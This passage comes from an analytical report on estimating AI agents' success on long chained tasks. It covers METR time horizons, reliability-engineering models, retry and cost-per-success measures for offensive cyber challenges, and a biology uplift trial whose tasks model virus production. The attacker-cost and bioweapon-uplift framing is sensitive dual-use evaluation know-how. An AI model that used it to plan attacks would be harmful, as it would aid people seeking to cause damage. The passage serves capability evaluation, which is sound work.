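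METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and METR's curve for another seven, while an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured METR's. The two curves give similar predictions when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, the range that provides most of the information.

In a reply, Ord accepted that hazard rates fall. Ord pointed out that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well as the simpler one, so the better fit alone would not have settled the question. Ord was persuaded because κ came out below 1 for every model. Ord also noted that the 99% horizons of the two fitted curves differ by a factor of 20. The factor is only two in the table because both curves there have the same 80% horizon. Small differences between fitted slopes have a much larger effect at 99%.

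This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know when an agent becomes highly reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR (2026) also warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and shorten an agent's 80% horizon.

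### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard can appear even when no agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths and don't show when the agent failed within a run. If some tasks are harder per hour than others, averaging them produces a falling hazard even when the hazard in each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay.

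Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets through each hour of work with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 runs at each length.

| Task length | Easy tasks passed, of 500 | Hard tasks passed, of 500 | Overall success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 450 | 150 | 60% | 40% |
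| 2 hours | 405 | 45 | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 365 | 14 | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 328 | 4 | 33% | 12% |

The apparent hazard falls from 40% to 12% because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group. The agent is no more reliable in the fourth hour than in the first. A prediction based only on the 60% success rate on one-hour tasks and a constant hazard would give 13% success at four hours, when the actual rate is 33%.

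METR's results contain a mixture of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same result. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, with every run independent, the figure would be about 60%. Tasks of equal length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so at least part of the falling hazard probably comes from mixing easier and harder tasks. Hamilton's comparison with people may have the same problem,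 since people also differ in skill.

If the hazard falls because agents become more reliable as they work, evaluators can expect the later stages of a particular chain to go better than the early ones. They can't expect this if the hazard falls only because the data contain a mixture of easy and hard tasks, since a hard task stays hard to the end.

### A few hard decisions

Compounding-error models also assume that a longer task gives the agent proportionally more chances to fail. That may be wrong if most steps are routine and most failures happen at a few hard decisions, such as choosing an approach or working out why something is broken.

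If a 100-step task has 97 routine steps that an agent gets right 99.99% of the time each, and three hard decisions that it gets right 80% of the time each, the agent will complete the task in about 51% of runs. At the same rates, it would complete a 200-step task with three hard decisions 50% of the time. The pⁿ formula, fitted to the shorter task, would predict 26%, which would be correct only if the longer task had six hard decisions.

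Some of the evidence supports this view. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI models' results, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length, and found that it hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent that passes 90% of 2-minute tasks would pass only 21% of 30-minute ones. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with a changing environment. Of the 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 that they examined, 16 ended because the agent gave up too early and 6 because it planned badly or chose the wrong tool.

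However, difficulty did rise fairly steadily with length outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes. Small errors could be accumulating, or longer tasks could simply contain more hard decisions. The running-total experiment involves no hard decisions, so it shows that small errors alone can end a long run, but the best reasoning models in that experiment already made very few such errors. A handful of difficult points probably explains most failures of current agents better than a small, equal risk at every step, though METR's success rates can't settle this because they don't show where each run failed.

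### Beyond the longest tasks

Evaluators can locate an agent's 50% horizon only if they have tasks that it often fails. Once the agent passes nearly all the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. If the agent passed every task, no finite value of h would fit best, because a larger value would always fit slightly better.

METR has already run into this limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR then introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, but acknowledged that even this suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, although the longest tasks took about 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* had pointed out a similar weakness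 earlier, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for new models, so one or two more successes there could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid human timing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

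The tasks METR added in November 2026 extend the range it can measure, but predictions beyond the longest of them still depend on the curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising with length at the same rate. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply.

### What the formulas can do for one chained task

An error rate is useful for rough planning. An agent needs to pass each stage about 97.9% of the time to complete a 32-stage chain in half of its runs. If it passes typical stages only 90% of the time, evaluators can expect few or no full successes unless it can recover from errors. A time horizon can also give a first estimate for a new task if the task resembles those in the suite. METR's horizons come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and it later found very different values in other fields.

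Neither kind of model accounts for a bottleneck stage. The five-stage agent completes 13% of its runs, which corresponds to a constant success rate of 66.6% per stage. With that rate, the formula gives the correct end-to-end success rate, but almost all of its other predictions are wrong.

| | Constant rate of 66.6% | Actual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the first two stages | 44% | 81% |
| Completes the chain if a person does stage three | 20% | 66% |
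| Completes the chain with a sixth stage as easy as stage one | 9% | 12% |
| Completes the chain with a sixth stage as hard as stage three | 9% | 3% |

Measuring length in human time doesn't help, because a bottleneck stage can be short. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours, one of its stages takes five minutes, and an agent completes the whole task 13% of the time. Under a constant hazard rate, the agent would pass the five-minute stage about 99% of the time. But it might fail that stage in four runs out of five and complete the other stages easily. A constant hazard rate also can't reproduce a sudden stop like GLM-5.2's after step 11 of The Last Ones.

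Evaluators could give each kind of stage its own failure rate, but they would then need trials of every kind, including the hardest. They would lose the main advantage of predicting success from a single number.

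## What do retries, other routes and shared causes of failure change?

The checkpoint product and the pⁿ formula both describe an agent with one route to the goal and one attempt at each stage. In practice, an agent can often retry a stage or take another route. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often machines and industrial plants fail, have standard methods for calculating how much a second attempt or route helps, including when it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

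### Series and parallel systems

A series system works only if every part works. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, the system's success rate is the product of its parts' success rates. This requires that the first failure stops the system and that the parts fail independently, at least until that failure. The rule is called Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. For example, two parts that work 95% and 80% of the time make a system that works 76% of the time. If all the parts are equally reliable, Lusser's law becomes the pⁿ formula. A constant hazard rate is the same rule applied to many tiny parts.

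Unlike the chain rule, Lusser's law gives the wrong answer if success at one stage is linked to success at the next. An agent that passes each of five stages on the same fifth of its targets (the systems or problems it works on) completes the chain 20% of the time, but the law gives 0.032%.

A parallel system works if at least one part works, so engineers multiply the failure probabilities instead. Suppose the five-stage agent has a second route through stage three, which it passes half of the time. An engineer would draw the task as a block diagram:

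```
                            ┌── 3a: 0.2 ──┐
start ── 1: 0.9 ── 2: 0.9 ──┤             ├── 4: 0.9 ── 5: 0.9 ── goal
                            └── 3b: 0.5 ──┘
```

If the two routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent passes stage three 60% of the time. End-to-end success is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 39%. Evaluators who knew only about route 3a would calculate a checkpoint product of 13%, giving a horizon residual of about −1.1. Højmark and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction when their agents left the planned route.

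An agent usually tries the second route only after the first has failed. Engineers call this a standby system, and NIST gives the example of a computer with a 45% chance of surviving a two-year space mission. Adding a spare that stays off until the first computer fails raises the chance to 81%, compared with 70% if both run from the start, because the spare doesn't wear out while it waits. An agent has no such advantage, because its failed first attempt used some of the time and tokens that it could have spent on the second route.

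### Event trees

A block diagram can't easily show that one result changes the chances of the next. For this, engineers use an event tree, which starts from an initial event and branches at each later success or failure. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, give an example in which an initial event happens 0.1 times per unit of time. On one path through the tree, safety system A fails (probability 0.02), system B works (0.97), system C fails (0.03) and the crew steps in successfully (0.95). The frequency of that path is

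0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.000055

Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the path, so this is the chain rule applied to failures as well as successes. On another path, where A and B both fail, the tree leaves out C and the crew because neither can change the outcome. Similarly, evaluators have no result for the stages after an agent's fatal failure.

The agent with two routes has two successful paths:

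| Path | Calculation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes stage three by route 3a | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 13% |
| Fails route 3a, then passes by route 3b | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 26% |

The 0.5 in the second row must be the success rate on route 3b *after route 3a has failed*. If the agent can pass route 3b on half of all targets, including every target where route 3a works, it would pass route 3b on only 37.5% of the targets where route 3a fails, because (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375. End-to-end success would then be 33% instead of 39%.

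An event tree can also have more than two branches at one point. Cross and Youngblood use three branches for what is inside a well's safety valve when it has to close: nothing, drill pipe or casing. The contents affect which later equipment can help. If a stage has several valid solutions, such as different database designs, evaluators could give each one a branch and measure later success separately.

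### Which stage matters most?

Birnbaum importance measures how much a system's success rate changes when one part's success rate changes slightly. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines it as a partial derivative and shows that it equals the system's success rate when the part always works minus the system's success rate when the part never works. A series system always fails if one part never works, so a part's importance is the product of all the other parts' success rates.

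In the original five-stage task, stage three has an importance of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and every other stage has an importance of 0.15. Raising stage three from 0.2 to 0.9 lifts end-to-end success from 13% to 59%, while making any other stage perfect lifts it only to about 15%. The second route changes these values:

| Part | Importance with one route | Importance with two routes | End-to-end success with two routes if this part is perfect |
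|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 44% |
| Route 3a | 0.66 | 0.33 | 66% |
| Route 3b | – | 0.52 | 66% |

The easy stages become three times as important because more runs now get past stage three. Route 3b, the stronger of the two routes, is more important than 3a. An extra percentage point on 3b helps whenever 3a fails, which is 80% of the time, while an extra point on 3a helps only when 3b fails, which is 50% of the time.

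Rausand suggests starting a reliability study with rough estimates, calculating the importance of each part, and then collecting better data mainly for the important ones. Evaluators who use early trials to find the hard stage take the same approach.

Rausand also warns that the definition does not work for dependent parts, and this can seriously mislead evaluators who use rates from full runs. If a person did stage one for the agent that understands the software in half of its runs, the other runs would fail at stage two instead, and success would stay at 50%. The formula predicts 100%, because the agent's pass rates on the two stages are 0.5 and 1. The estimate of 66% success for the five-stage agent with help at stage three likewise assumes that the rescued runs would do as well at stages four and five as the runs that got there without help.

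### Retrying the same target

If the five-stage agent makes ten independent attempts at the whole task, it will succeed at least once about three times in four. Retrying only the hard stage is more efficient. If the agent can tell when it has passed stage three and gets ten independent tries at it within one run, each with a 0.2 chance of success, it will pass the stage 89% of the time, about as often as with a single try at 0.9. It will finish 59% of its runs overall.

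These figures depend on whether the 0.2 means that the agent has a 20% chance of passing stage three on every try, or that it always passes on one target in five and never on the others. A test with one attempt per target can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent completes 13% of its runs in both. But in the second case, its chance of completing a randomly chosen target can't exceed 20%, however many times it retries.

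| Attempts at the same target | At least one success, independent tries | At least one success, fixed targets | All successes, independent tries | All successes, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 19.2% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 20.0% | Below 0.001% | 0.3% |

The difference disappears if each agent makes one attempt on each of ten different targets, because both then have the same 75.5% chance of at least one success.

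Real agents often resemble the second case. In 83% of the model-task pairs that Nguyen and Fithian studied, every run had the same result. But Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so a failed run there did not mean that every retry would fail. If its true success rate was 30%, ten more attempts would have a 97% chance of including at least one success. Evaluators need several runs on each of several targets to tell the two cases apart.

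### Once in k tries, or every time?

The table uses two common measures of repeated attempts. Success at least once in k tries is often written pass@k, and success in all k tries is written pass^k. For independent attempts with success rate p, they are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all k successes = pᵏ

In reliability engineering, these are the two extreme cases of what NIST calls an r-out-of-n system, which works if at least r of its n parts work. Setting r to 1 gives a parallel system, and setting r to n gives a series system. If p differs between tasks, evaluators have to calculate the measure for each task before averaging, for the same reason that they multiply stage rates within each task before averaging.

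Measuring whether all k tries succeed suits an operator, such as a company that runs an agent every night and needs it to work each time. Measuring whether at least one try succeeds suits an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts. The security company Irregular writes in *When Success Rates Mislead* that this applies when the attacker has many possible targets, a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, and failure has few consequences.

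For an attacker who needs to get into one specific, well-defended system, success within the first few attempts matters more than success within hundreds, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close off the route for good. Evaluators therefore have to decide which kind of attacker concerns them before they choose k.

### Common-cause failure

A backup may fail together with the part it is supposed to replace. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* defines common-cause failure as the failure of two or more similar components for a similar reason during the same mission. Its example is two valves of similar design on separate lines in the same environment. The valves are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would suggest.

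Shared causes can have a large effect even if they are rare. If each valve fails 1% of the time, independently, both fail in 1 mission out of 10,000. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail in about 11 missions out of 10,000. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes a widely used model that estimates common-cause failures from their observed ratio to independent ones.

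Repeated attempts by one AI model, like valves of the same design, can all fail for the same reason. They share the model's training, prompt and harness, so a missing skill or a badly worded instruction can affect every attempt. Trying a different model may raise the chance of at least one success more than another attempt by the same model would, even if that different model has a lower average success rate.

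### Measuring dependence

Analysts in the nuclear industry have a formula for a similar problem, in which an operator who has made one mistake is more likely to make the next. It comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, set out in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP starts with f, the chance that a person fails an action when nothing has gone wrong before it. After an earlier failure, it raises f by an amount that depends on which of five levels of dependence the analyst chooses.

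The table applies the formulas to a reliable action (f = 1%) and to the agent's hard stage (f = 80%). The last column treats the agent's second try at the stage as the later action.

| Dependence | Chance of failure after an earlier failure | If f = 1% | If f = 80% | Agent passes the hard stage within two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | f | 1% | 80% | 36% |
| Low | (1 + 19f) / 20 | 6% | 81% | 35% |
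| Moderate | (1 + 6f) / 7 | 15% | 83% | 34% |
| High | (1 + f) / 2 | 51% | 90% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The agent that always passes on one target in five has complete dependence, because once it fails on a target, every retry on that target also fails. Low dependence barely changes the chance of a second failure at an unreliable stage, but it makes a second failure of a reliable part six times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

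Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

chance of failure after an earlier failure = a + (1 − a)f

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The original handbook documented no basis for the three middle values and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

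Yang and Park estimated a from errors that students made while operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each pair had at most 16 trials and only one or two cases in which both actions failed, so chance could explain much of this spread. They also took f from another method, not their own data.

The same calculation would work for AI agents, and evaluators can collect far more data. Suppose an agent attempts a stage once on each of 100 targets and fails on 80, so f = 0.8. It then retries those 80 and fails again on 76, or 95%. The degree of dependence is (0.95 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 75%. An evaluator who assumed independence would have expected 16 of the retries to succeed, but only 4 did.

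### The cost of one success

For an attacker who can keep trying, cost may be the main obstacle. Irregular therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. It gives two results from its own tests of a leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
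| Finding a misuse of cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The second challenge has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much to solve. Part of the difference comes from the step limit, which Irregular set at 1,000 per run on the second challenge and 100 on the first. Most of the spending went on failed runs. A successful run cost only $2.87 on the first challenge and $7.15 on the second, because the model stopped when it reached the goal.

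Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs this little. That is reasonable only for attackers who can switch targets. If the five-stage agent costs $10 per run, its expected cost per success is $76. In the version with fixed targets, this figure is correct only for an attacker who moves to a new target after each attempt. An attacker who keeps retrying one target will pay about $15 on average if that target is among the 20% the agent can handle, and otherwise will never succeed.

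The expected cost is also only an average. If attempts are independent, a buyer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to budget about three times as much, or roughly $670 for the first challenge. When successes are rare, the estimate is very uncertain. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of about 4.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

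The measure is undefined when every run fails. Irregular recommends reporting how much evaluators spent before they stopped, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one they abandoned after $2. It also suggests reporting token counts, because an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year as prices fall.

### A million steps without an error

Retrying a whole task becomes hopeless when the chain is long enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much more correcting errors at every step can achieve. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

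They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, points out that isolating steps stops errors from building up in the text the model sees. But even with isolated steps, a model that makes one error per 1,000 moves will get all the moves right only about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts.

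Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins with a required lead of d votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

With independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a small increase in the required lead has an enormous effect:

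| Required lead | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without error. Voting was affordable because each answer was short and easy to compare. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and under the paper's formula the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher at the same error rate.

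Common-cause failure appeared here too. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were often signs of confused reasoning. If a wrong answer had been the most common one on even a single move, more votes would have made the system more likely to choose it.

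The experiment tested whether the model could follow a known strategy, not find one. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also decided how to split up the work. With enough voting, they solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. Many chained tasks are harder to check than either. Two good plans for a research project rarely match word for word, and an agent may not learn that its plan was wrong until many stages later.

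## What if people get further at each step but finish no more often?

Scores for progress and completion can also disagree when people do the work and AI only advises them. In this setting, evaluators measure uplift, which is how much access to AI changes what people can do. In the largest laboratory trial of uplift so far, people with AI got further at almost every step than people without it, but no more of them finished.

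*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters switched off.

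Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They received goals but no instructions, couldn't ask anyone for help, and could retry each task as often as they liked. The primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

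### How chained was the trial?

Only part of the core sequence was a chain. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. But they could work on cloning at the same time, and failing at it didn't block virus production, because the researchers supplied the material needed for that task, which worked like a supplied checkpoint.

The other two tasks blocked very little. Micropipetting came before everything else, but participants who kept failing it could move on after ten days. RNA quantification opened late in the trial for logistical reasons and did not depend on the core tasks.

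The primary outcome is therefore not quite end-to-end success. Nobody had to carry their own product through the whole workflow, obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks. Within each task, however, the steps mostly formed a chain.

### Completion rates

The table gives the number of people who succeeded. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

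| Outcome | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
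| RNA quantification | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%), but Hong and colleagues ran several tests and did not adjust for the number of them.

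The AI group did better at two of the three core tasks but slightly worse at completing all three. Of the 14 people with AI who succeeded at virus production, 4 also completed the other core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9 without AI. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in five. Two more completions would have raised the AI group's completion rate to 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI.

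Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, says that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is true only if each chance is conditional on success at the tasks before it. Nobody could succeed at virus production without cell culture, so the virus production rate already accounts for both. An evaluator who assumed that cloning was independent would multiply that rate by the cloning rate and predict that 2.8% of people with AI and 2.2% without it would complete all three tasks. The actual rates were about twice as high with AI and three times as high without it, probably because the same capable people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production.

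### Pooling the five tasks

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the primary outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.

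For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The range of 0.69 to 2.4 in Active Site's summary probably comes from this interval. The estimate is above 1, even though fewer people with AI completed the sequence, because the model also uses data from the other tasks. Pooling the data this way is reasonable only if AI helps to a similar degree on all the tasks.

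The researchers added this model after the trial. Before they knew who was in which group, they had planned the analyses of the primary outcome, success at each task, a milestone partway through each task, and time to success. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they knew the groups. They describe their analysis of smaller steps as exploratory, so it is better suited to suggesting an effect than to confirming one.

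### Progress through 22 steps

In three of the four tasks after micropipetting, more people with AI than without it reached the planned milestone, though none of these differences was significant. In virus production, 10 people with AI reached the milestone but 14 succeeded at the task, so the milestone can't have been a necessary stage.

Hong and colleagues divided the same four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17. Cell culture, cloning and virus production have 17 steps in total (5, 7 and 5), so that figure almost certainly excludes the 5 steps of RNA quantification.

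Hong and colleagues show this progress as stepwise survival curves. Each curve starts with everyone in a group and falls at each step to the share who completed it. In cloning, for example, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones and 12 finished. Because everyone stays in the denominator, random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair at every step. But the curves assume that the steps have a fixed order and nobody can skip one. They also treat people who ran out of time or chose to work on another task the same as people who tried the step and failed.

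A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people worked on all four tasks. The lead is therefore not comparable to getting at least 21 heads in 22 fair coin tosses, which would happen only about once in 180,000 tries. Some early steps, such as reporting a start or requesting materials, also take little skill. A group that was only quicker to begin could lead at many steps.

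### What the ordinal regression assumes

Ordinal regression uses the furthest step that each person reached. Hong and colleagues fitted a separate model to each task:

log(odds of reaching step k or beyond) = aₖ + b × AI

The odds are the probability of reaching the step divided by the probability of not reaching it. "AI" is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest. Each step has its own aₖ, so evaluators need to know only the order of the steps and don't have to give them arbitrary weights, as they would for a partial-progress score.

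The effect of AI, b, is the same at every step, which is called the proportional-odds assumption. If AI multiplies the odds of reaching each step by 1.5, it raises the share who reach an easy step from 50% to 60% and the share who reach a hard one from 10% to 14%.

The models' estimated probability that AI improved progress ranges from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Even at 81%, a benefit is about four times as likely as no benefit.

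But the proportional-odds assumption implies that help with early steps carries through to the end, and the trial leaves that in doubt. In cell culture, the data fit the assumption well, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 at the milestone and 1.8 at completion. In cloning, the ratio is about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at completion. That difference could be due to chance, but a single value of b can't represent it. The regression provides modest evidence that AI helped people get further, but little evidence about whether it helped them finish.

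### Where the extra progress went

If AI helps more people reach the late steps and they pass those steps at the same rate as before, more people will finish. This trial found no such increase, so either random variation masked one or the pass rate at the late steps fell.

The pass rate at the last step can fall without AI making anyone worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 people reach the last step without AI, and 15 of them pass it. AI then brings another 20 people to that step, but they are less skilled and only one passes. The pass rate drops from 50% to 32%, while completions rise from 15 to 16. A trial with 100 people per group could not detect such a small increase in completions.

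AI can also help people start and then mislead them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) used chat transcripts and lab notebooks to check what the AI group did in the cloning task. Of the 56 people recorded as requesting the correct materials, many also requested incorrect ones. Only 29 people used a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

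This changes where the bottleneck seems to be. By the original count, only 21% of people with the correct materials finished, which suggests they lacked practical skill. Of those with a workable approach, 41% finished. The others might have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. But many had already gone wrong at a decision that needed no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice.

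Better advice on cloning alone would have had a limited effect on the primary outcome. Only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone had finished cloning, at most 18% of that group could have completed all three core tasks.

### What experts expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a completion rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

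The trial is strong evidence against the 15-point gain in the median forecast, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial's interval for the ratio includes that value.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks, they put the risk at 0.7%.

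### Little added danger, or too little data?

Active Site considers the trial some evidence against a large effect. The participants' opinions support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI became less convinced during the trial that the AI was helping them.

A moderate effect is much harder to exclude. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The completion result is therefore best understood as inconclusive about moderate uplift, not as evidence that there was none.

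The trial may also underestimate what people could do with the same models. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author of the trial notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

### Newer models and other users

The extra progress could also have been an early sign of higher completion with later models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written questions better. The forecasters expected only a small change, with a median prediction of 7% completion with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

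No comparable laboratory results for 2026 models appear to be public yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the tasks were done on computers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans using either its own new model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gave novices material uplift, but the comparison was not statistically significant, had a large outlier and involved no laboratory work. The company says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

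The METR post recommends repeating large trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post therefore also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to test. A novice may be weak at every stage, so help with one stage rarely leads to completion. Much like the five-stage agent, a trained biologist may lack only one skill, so help with it could make a large difference. Experts can also recognise bad advice more easily. On this view, AI could make experts more dangerous well before a trial with novices detects anything.

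There are far more novices than experts, so uplift for novices still matters. But this trial doesn't directly measure uplift for experts, who are harder to recruit and differ more from one another. Researchers could reduce the effect of those differences by having each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

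## What do dangerous-capability thresholds ask for, and what evidence have developers used?

The novices in the biology trial did the work themselves, and AI only advised them. Some capability thresholds concern this kind of help, while others concern what a model can do alone. Thresholds also differ in whether they cover one stage of an attack or the whole chain, so different scores are relevant to different thresholds.

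### The wording of the thresholds

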